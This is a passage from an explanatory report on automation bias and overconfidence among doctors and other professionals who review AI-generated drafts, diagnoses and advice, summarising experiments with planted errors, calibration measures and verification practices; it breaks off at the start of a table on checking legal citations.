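Accepting a draft also saves work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,784 crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Each saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse gas figure given with each table was correct. An AI had supposedly extracted these figures, but the researchers had chosen them. When participants judged a figure wrong, half only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

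The extra step made people flag fewer figures. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. In signal detection terms, they became less willing to flag an error but no worse at recognising one. Rejecting a draft takes a doctor even more work, because it may mean writing a new reply or telephoning the patient.

Saved effort doesn't explain all the missed errors, however. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. They spent about the same time on wrong figures as on right ones. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth did not help, and Beck and colleagues suspect people were already trying their best.

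Trust in the source is another possible cause. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did.

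This result doesn't show that a clinic should choose sceptics to review its drafts. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, so someone who flagged every figure would have been right 57% of the time. Suspicion helps much less when only one draft in twenty is wrong. The researchers also didn't assign people their attitudes, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as knowing more about the subject.

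A machine's advice may also make people feel less responsible for the result. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Imposing accountability did help in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), where students who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds.

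Responsibility can also push people towards accepting the machine's answer. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, wrong AI results for chest X-rays swayed radiologists less when researchers told them that the results would be deleted instead of kept in the patient's file. If a radiologist disagrees with a saved result, the file shows that they overruled the machine, which could look bad if the machine was right. A doctor who worries about blame might check a draft more carefully or just accept it, depending on which mistake would be easier to defend.

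### A trial with planted errors

The most direct test with doctors and a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues. They recruited 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

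Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Three assessors, who did not know which group a doctor belonged to, graded each doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

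Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with an interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points in the preprint. The version published in the journal *NEJM AI* has the same averages but a narrower interval. In the preprint, the doctors' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

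These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group came with a sound one. If the two groups did equally well on the cases with sound recommendations, the second group scored about 62% on the cases with planted errors, a fall of 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the fall among those who consulted it was nearer 33 points.

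Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information lowers accuracy, whatever its source. This is a strong objection because both groups received ChatGPT's recommendations, and only the correctness of the recommendations differed. The trial therefore shows how much wrong advice lowered accuracy, but not how much of that drop occurred because the advice came from a machine. The same errors in a textbook might have lowered accuracy as much.

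To settle the question, a study would need a group of doctors who read the same flawed recommendations but believed a senior colleague had written them. If they did just as badly, the cause would be wrong advice in general, whereas if they did better, doctors would be deferring to the machine in particular. A group given no recommendations would show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

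An earlier experiment made much the same comparison with X-rays. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors eight chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists were about 40% more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and doctors in internal and emergency medicine were about 38% more accurate. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to the accuracy of either the radiologists or the other doctors.

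The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, but their decisions didn't reflect those ratings. Reviewers' opinions of a tool are therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them.

This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, though not conclusively. In a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and doctors were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from an AI. So the label can matter, at least when the advice is correct. Neither experiment used text from a language model, which may be more persuasive than a short note on an X-ray.

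Even if machines have no special authority, their advice reaches doctors differently from a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can offer a diagnosis before they have formed a view. Colleagues also give opinions on only a few difficult cases, while drafting software can supply an opinion for every message in the inbox. So even if doctors are equally likely to follow wrong advice from either source, software could lead to far more errors.

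The trial also doesn't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every doctor had taken it, only that the course did not make them immune. The same team later tested warning signals with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Drafted replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues studied a task closer to clearing an inbox than diagnosing a written case is. In a simulation, twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington reviewed 18 drafted replies, editing them as they saw fit before sending them. Four drafts contained a serious error.

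Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about Covid vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach bugs to a parent whose child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

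In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewing AI-generated drafts missed about two thirds of the four errors on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

Seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft and still left the error in, perhaps after softening a sentence or adding a greeting. An edit therefore doesn't prove to a manager that the doctor checked the medicine.

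The study has no group of doctors who answered the same messages without a draft. Some doctors might have missed the blood clot anyway or given the same outdated vaccine advice from memory, so the two thirds can't all be attributed to automation bias. The sample is also small. But 22% of the drafts contained an error, which is probably more than in a real inbox, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

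A larger project at Dartmouth estimated how much drafts differ from what doctors would write. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care staff at an American hospital system. They used about 144,000 to train models and built three test sets, of 100 to 300 messages each, for comparing drafts with clinicians' replies. A language model made the comparison sentence by sentence and estimated what the clinician would have to change, but no doctor actually edited a draft.

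The comparison gives two proportions. Precision (P) is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and recall (R) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The score for each draft combines them:

Edit-F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

The best commercial model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about the themes of a good reply, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. The clinician would therefore delete about four fifths of its text and still have to write more than half of the reply. Its average score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. This interpretation assumes that deleting a sentence takes as much work as writing one, so the figure is a rough guide to effort and a poor measure of time.

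When another clinician's reply was used as the draft, it scored only 0.24. Doctors' replies differ from one another just as much as a draft differs from a doctor's own reply, so most of that difference is not error. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a draft is safe.

The drafts often leave out questions that clinicians ask. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, while models without special adaptation did so in 2% and 5%. These models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

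The draft about diet gives no sign that the doctor still needs information. A doctor who began with the patient's message would probably ask about pregnancy early on, but one who began with the draft might spend the time deciding whether the dietary advice was sound.

Doctors keep much more of a draft's text than they would if they edited it to match what they would have written themselves. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed clinicians using drafts in a language other than English at one hospital. The clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft typically kept 86% of its wording. They wrote faster but spent longer reading before they acted, so they saved no time overall.

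The two studies involved different hospitals, models and messages, so the gap between their results can't measure the pull precisely. Some of the pull is harmless, since a doctor may accept a good sentence that they would have phrased differently. It does harm when the draft leaves out a question the doctor would have asked and the doctor doesn't add it.

### Experience

Experience should help, because an experienced reviewer is more likely to have a competing answer in mind. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), before hospitals widely used language models. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to be from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

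| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with different levels of experience performed almost equally well when the system's suggestions were right. Differences between them appeared only when the system was wrong. In those cases, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time. A hospital that tested its staff with an accurate system could wrongly conclude that experience no longer mattered.

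The most experienced group had only five radiologists, and none of the groups rated the same images without suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal for further research, not proof. The size of the benefit from experience is therefore uncertain.

Gaube and colleagues found a similar pattern across specialties, but with wide variation within each. Among radiologists, 28% answered incorrectly in both cases where the advice was wrong, and another 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. Among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, the figures were 42% and 17%. With two such cases per doctor, some of this variation is chance. None of the personal characteristics the team measured, including years of experience, predicted who would follow wrong advice, so a clinic can't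 identify its best reviewers by seniority alone.

### When professionals give the machine too little weight

Professionals also ignore good advice, which is called under-reliance. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model scored 92% by itself, so the doctors with access had better answers available than they gave.

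*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of the problem. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimate of the probability of each disease and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, while the clinical history did.

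The radiologists did not ignore the system. Their own estimates moved towards it, but not in the right way. To analyse this, Agarwal and colleagues compare people with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence according to the rules of probability. In simplified form:

Final odds = (own odds)^a × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

Here odds are the chance that the disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent, given what the radiologist has already seen. For an ideal reasoner, a and b both equal 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI's evidence too much weight relative to one's own, and automation neglect as giving it too little, which is what the radiologists did.

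The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. This mistake partly offset their tendency to give the prediction too little weight. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 4 to 1. If the AI's prediction were independent, it would multiply those odds by 4. Because it is partly a response to the same shadow, it should multiply them by only 1.5, giving 6 to 1, or 86%. Treating the prediction as independent gives 16 to 1, or 94%. If the radiologist also gives it only half the proper weight (b = 0.5), it multiplies the odds by 2, and the result is 8 to 1, or 89%.

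In the model, neglect alone would never make advice harmful, because a radiologist who underweights good evidence still gains something from it. Counting the same evidence twice, however, can make a radiologist less accurate than having no help. In the experiment, the AI's predictions helped when they were very certain and hurt when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

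These results limit what experiments with planted errors can show. An ideal reasoner with an accurate adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice, because the adviser is usually right. Each such case is over-reliance in this report's sense, but whether it reflects poor judgement depends on what other evidence was within reach. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that were never wrong, so following the aid when it contradicted them was plainly a mistake. A doctor who has a faulty draft but can open the medication list with one click is in a similar position.

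A large hospital trial offers a different kind of contrary evidence. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres. Some talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the chatbot produced a report with a history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. If the 111 specialists had simply copied these reports, their notes should have looked different from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot, but a statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart.

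Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text directly. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the reports had no influence. The reports agreed with the specialists' diagnoses in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%, while the remaining notes were blank. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion a specialist would have reached alone, the notes would look alike whether or not the specialist had relied on it. A specialist's reliance would be easier to detect in cases where the chatbot was wrong, but the researchers did not plant any errors.

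The specialists had some protection that a doctor clearing an inbox lacks. They spent 15 seconds on the report, then spoke to the patient for about three minutes, so they gathered new evidence before deciding. The inbox doctor may have only the message, the draft and an unopened chart.

### When each kind of error appears

Whether an inattentive reviewer relies too much or too little on a machine's output depends largely on what happens if they do nothing. A drafted reply goes out as written unless the doctor changes it, so inattention leads to over-reliance, but a probability beside an X-ray has no effect unless the radiologist uses it, so inattention leads to under-reliance. The same doctor could send a faulty reply unchanged and disregard a sound risk score.

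People who have already reached a conclusion tend to discount other people's advice, as Gaube and colleagues note from earlier research. This protects reviewers from the machine's errors but also stops them from using it to correct their own.

People tend to rely too little on a system after seeing it make mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make an error avoided it afterwards, even though it outperformed humans. But in Beck's own study, seeing three wrong figures at the start hardly changed how participants judged the rest. One reason may be that participants did not learn which figures were wrong, and people have to recognise an error before it can put them off. If so, users will keep trusting a model whose errors are polished enough to go unnoticed.

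Low use of a tool is not necessarily under-reliance, however. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts they were offered and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. They may have rejected good replies, or they may have judged correctly that the drafts did not suit their patients. To tell which, a clinic would have to check whether the rejected drafts were sound.

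When doctors rewrite drafts needlessly, the extra time shows up in their working hours, but an error sent to a patient may go unnoticed. A clinic is therefore likely to notice under-reliance first and encourage its doctors to accept more drafts. The doctors will then send more wrong drafts unless they also get better at telling correct drafts from wrong ones.

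## Overconfidence in professional judgement

A doctor who feels sure that the ibuprofen reply is right has little reason to open the patient's medication list. Skipping the list saves time if doctors who feel that sure are nearly always right, but if they are often wrong, they will miss errors that checking would have caught. Psychologists were measuring how well people's confidence matches their accuracy long before professionals began reviewing drafts from language models.

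### Measuring overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated reviewer who gives many verdicts with 90% confidence is right about nine times in ten. Overconfidence is the gap between the two:

Overconfidence = mean confidence − share of verdicts that are right

Suppose a reviewer judges 20 drafts, feels 90% sure of each verdict and gets 14 right. The reviewer's accuracy is 70%, so the overconfidence is 20 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would get 14 or fewer right in only about 1% of such sets.

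An average can hide mistakes that cancel out, as when a reviewer is too sure about hard drafts and not sure enough about easy ones. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, avoids this by scoring each verdict separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower scores are better. The reviewer in the example scores (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 20 = 0.25, which is what anyone would get by saying "50%" every time. Other reviewers could get the same 14 verdicts right and score better:

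| Confidence in the 20 verdicts | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all of them | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% for all of them | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten (nine right), 50% for ten (five right) | 0 | 0.17 |

A reviewer who is 70% confident in every verdict and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but that confidence doesn't help anyone decide which drafts to check again. A reviewer who is more confident in some verdicts than others can recheck the doubtful ones.

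### Forecasters, doctors and estate agents

Professionals can be well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that when American weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained close to 70% of the time. Doctors did much worse in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981). They estimated the chance of pneumonia in patients with a cough before each patient had a chest X-ray. When they put the chance at nearly 90%, roughly one in five patients had pneumonia. Some of this may have been caution, since missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, but a cautious doctor can order the X-ray without overstating the odds.

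Professionals' confidence also falls too little as tasks get harder. *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (Meyer et al., 2013) tested 118 doctors on two easier and two harder written cases. The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If those ratings are read as percentages, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 17 points on the easier cases and about 58 on the harder ones.

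*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* offers a plausible reason for overconfidence. Doctors need the same knowledge to judge whether a diagnosis is correct as to make it. Someone who has never learned that ibuprofen and warfarin interact gives wrong advice and sees no reason to doubt it. The paper cites a review by Fischhoff, who found that warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence.

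Dentists and dental students showed a similar pattern in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*. On the case they found easiest, 70% answered correctly, with an average confidence of 7.2 out of 10. On the hardest case, 35% answered correctly, with an average confidence of 6.3.

Confidence is still of some use in predicting accuracy. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of melanoma on the face, reports a strong association between the two, but its figures suggest that the practical benefit of knowing a participant's confidence was modest. Participants who felt mildly or very confident were right 53%, 66% and 78% of the time in three versions of the test, compared with 49%, 60% and 71% for all participants. A clinic that rechecked only the unconfident diagnoses would miss many errors.

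Professionals can also be wrong about what influenced them. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and value it. Everyone received the same information except the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. Their valuations moved by 41% of the difference between the listing prices, compared with 48% for the students. As Requarth (2026) recounts in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, the students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited the neighbourhood, the property's features and their own judgement.

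In ordinary sales, the listing price is some evidence of a house's value, so the agents weren't necessarily foolish to use it. Their mistake was to think they hadn't. Requarth describes a neuroscientist who asks an AI system for comments on her grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active". She may well spot scientific errors in the comments. But a comment can also change which problems seem worth discussing, even if she rejects the suggested fix, and she would have to notice that separately.

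### When experts can trust their intuition

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must contain signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those signs. They also agreed that an expert's confidence doesn't show that these conditions hold.

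Weather forecasters meet both conditions, because weather follows patterns and they find out the next day whether it rained. They have also been able to consult computer-generated rain probabilities since the 1970s, so working with a machine doesn't have to ruin calibration. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasts anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of their actions, with radiologists, who learn little about the abnormalities they miss.

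Reviewing a language model's drafts meets the first condition poorly, because right and wrong drafts read much the same. Some content, such as a dose outside the usual range, is a better sign of error than the style. But the mix of errors changes when a supplier replaces the model, so a doctor who has learned to spot invented kidney tests may not have learned to notice a missing warning about warfarin.

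Feedback is the bigger problem, because it depends on the reviewer's verdict. A doctor who flags a draft looks into it and learns whether the suspicion was right, but usually hears nothing more about a draft that passes. In the earlier clinic example, 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the doctor catches 15. If patients or colleagues later report one in ten of the 35 missed errors, the doctor will know of only 18 or 19 errors in total. The doctor will then seem to have caught about 80% of the errors, when the true figure is 30%. More years at this clinic would make the doctor more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

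Feedback is better in some other professions. A programmer who accepts faulty code may see it crash within minutes, though a security flaw can stay hidden for years. Feedback is generally worst for omissions. A lawyer who files a brief with an invented case may hear about it from the other side within weeks, but nobody may ever point out an argument the brief should have made.

Even when professionals receive feedback, it may help them judge their own accuracy only on easy cases. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* compared interns who received one of two kinds of feedback with interns who received none. On easy cases, differences in confidence accounted for 6% of the differences in accuracy among interns without feedback, and for 11% or 22% among those with it, depending on the kind. On difficult cases, the figure was never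 above 2%. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject before they can recognise the limits of what they know.

### Self-assessment when working with a model

A language model could make overconfidence worse by giving people polished answers that they could not have written. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice's essay used to look like a novice's work, but with a model it can look like an expert's. The writer and everyone else then lose a clue to the writer's ability.

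In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with the help of GPT-4o. Participants had to consult the model at least once on each problem, and they rated their confidence in each answer. On average, they got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5. The model by itself averaged 13.7.

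Participants were barely more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, averaging 82 and 77 on a scale from 0 to 100. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, a participant felt surer of the right one 62% of the time, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for people who only read a model's explanations. More than half the participants described relying heavily on the model, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

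The natural conclusion is that the model made them overconfident, but a second experiment doesn't support it. Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment and added a group who worked without AI:

| | With GPT-4o | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems right, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Participants with and without AI overestimated their scores by almost the same amount, so the model improved people's answers without reducing their overconfidence. Participants without AI made 10.3 errors and thought they had made 6.4, or 62% of the true number. Those with the model made 6.7 and thought they had made 2.9, or 43%. This is still a problem for anyone deciding whether to check their answers, because people using the model made fewer errors but their estimates accounted for a smaller share of them.

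In the first experiment, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. People also rated their own understanding, and those who overrate their logic may overrate their knowledge of AI too. Requarth reads too much into this result by taking it as a sign that knowing about AI degrades self-assessment.

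Other experiments also suggest that AI help has little effect on calibration. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), advice from a model made people more accurate without changing how closely their confidence in themselves tracked their accuracy. Their confidence in the model, by contrast, did not predict how well they did. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found underconfidence among 704 participants who predicted their scores on a six-item test. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 items on average, and those who had used AI without added feedback underestimated theirs by 0.53, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

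Whether people overestimate or underestimate themselves therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the AI. But most of these participants were members of the public, and none reviewed work in their own profession.

### Doctors who saw the outcomes

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors the quick feedback that reviewers usually lack. They recruited 223 doctors online for two experiments. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

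The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it did nothing. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answers were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

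| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Effectiveness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 |
| Drug works, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 |
| Drug useless, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 |
| Drug useless, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices helped hide the mistake. They gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A doctor who only compared the two groups' recovery rates would have concluded that the labels were right. To discover that they were wrong, the doctor had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. The second experiment is stronger evidence because both groups recovered equally often, and the doctors still rated the drug about 20 points more effective for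 one of them.

The high ratings of a useless drug are harder to interpret. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported how often patients got better after taking the drug instead of how much the drug improved their chances of recovery. That would explain why the ratings were high, but not why they differed between the labels.

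Only the 105 doctors in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability, once, after the last patient. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable", yet the labels had a large effect on treatment. Doctors who rated the AI higher did not follow the labels significantly more.

The doctors could learn about the disease only from the labels and outcomes, and they may have assumed that someone had already validated the system. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it could have been reasonable at first. The study had no group that saw cases without labels, and no group that believed a person had assigned the labels. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based, so any official-looking label may produce it. In a clinic, doctors have more knowledge they can use to challenge a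 machine, but they rarely see 60 outcomes in a row.

### When the expert is wrong and the model is right

Overconfident reviewers can also reject sound work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web search, got 49 final answers right. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After these were corrected, all the disputed answers were right.

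The specialists had written the problems in their own fields and had good reason to be confident in their solutions. They found their mistakes because they rechecked the working when the model's answers differed from theirs. If the model and a specialist had made the same mistake, nobody would have rechecked the answer, so this method can't show how many of the agreed answers are wrong.

Faulty answer keys are common in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors from six sets of test problems. The physicists attributed only 19 to the model. In 95 cases the model's answer was correct but had been marked wrong, sometimes because the model had written the same formula in a different form. The other 194 involved a wrong reference solution or a defective question. Those 194 can't all count as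 successes for the model, since an ambiguous question may have no single right answer. For four of the six sets, the team examined only problems on which every attempt by one model had been marked wrong, which makes faulty problems more likely to be included.

How much weight should an expert give to a model that disagrees? If exactly one of them is right and their errors are independent:

Odds that the model is right = [m ÷ (1 − m)] ÷ [e ÷ (1 − e)]

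Suppose an expert and a model disagree, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent. The odds that the model is right are then m(1 − e) ÷ [(1 − m)e], where m is the model's accuracy on that kind of question and e is the expert's. If the model is right 98% of the time and the expert 90%, the odds are 49 ÷ 9, or about 5.4 to 1, which gives the model an 84% chance of being right. An expert who is right 90% of the time but believes they are right 99% of the time would put the model's chance at 33% and reject an answer that is probably right.

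But the accuracies have to be measured on the kind of question in dispute. A model that answers 98% of general questions about painkillers correctly may do far worse on questions about a patient whose medication list it hasn't seen. A doctor who knows the patient takes warfarin should overrule it. In other disputes, the safest course is to adjudicate by comparing the evidence for each verdict, as the physicists did when they reopened their calculations.

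### How confidence decides when checking stops

Checking takes time, so reviewers have to stop somewhere. Suppose that opening the chart would always reveal an error if there was one. It is then worth opening when

chance that the draft is wrong × cost of a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose a doctor thinks a missed error is 50 times as bad as having to open a chart, and 5% of the drafts that look fine are wrong. Opening every chart is worthwhile, because 0.05 × 50 is 2.5, which is more than 1. If the doctor believes that only 1% are wrong, the result is 0.5, and opening none of them seems sensible. Being 99% sure instead of 95% sure therefore changes the decision for every draft.

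Doctors' confidence seems to affect how much they check. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of how doctors diagnose the disease, similarly describes doctors' judgement of their own knowledge as affecting whether they look for more information and when they settle on a diagnosis.

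Professionals who misjudge their own accuracy also put their checking effort into the wrong cases. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, trainee doctors often wanted to consult another resource, but only slightly more often in cases they got wrong (68%) than in cases they got right (59%), a difference that could be due to chance.

A reassuring sign in a model's answer, such as a citation, can also lead professionals to stop checking too early. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support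 the model, compared with 2 of 25 where none did.

The doctors had some reason to trust the citations, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most of them thought the citations supported the answer, and on 66% of the others. The comparison also can't show that the citations changed their minds, since doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. Chanda and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the claim that the doctors stopped looking because they felt sure is an inference.

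Stopping a check early also removes the chance to correct the overconfidence that caused it. A doctor who sends the ibuprofen reply without opening the medication list doesn't learn about the warfarin. If the patient later bleeds and goes to a hospital across town, the doctor may never connect the bleeding to the reply, and will feel just as sure about the next one.

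## Checking claims against sources, tests and calculations

Verification means checking a claim against something outside the text, such as a source, a test or a calculation. Rereading only compares parts of the text with each other. It can reveal that the dose in the first paragraph contradicts the dose in the third, but it can't expose a wrong claim that fits the rest of the text. Rereading the ibuprofen reply therefore won't help the doctor find the missing warfarin.

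The check also has to be independent of the draft. Suppose a draft gives a child's dose of paracetamol as 660 mg, based on 15 mg per kilogram and a weight of 44 kg. A doctor who redoes the multiplication with those figures will get 660 mg and be reassured, but has checked only the arithmetic. The child's chart gives the weight as 44 pounds, which is 20 kg, so the dose should be 300 mg.

### Four checks on a cited claim

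Law is a good place to study source checking, because a court filing depends on named authorities that anyone can look up. Suppose a model drafts a brief for a tenant, with the claim that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days and a citation to an appeal court's decision. The tenant's lawyer can make four checks.

| Check | What the lawyer does | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
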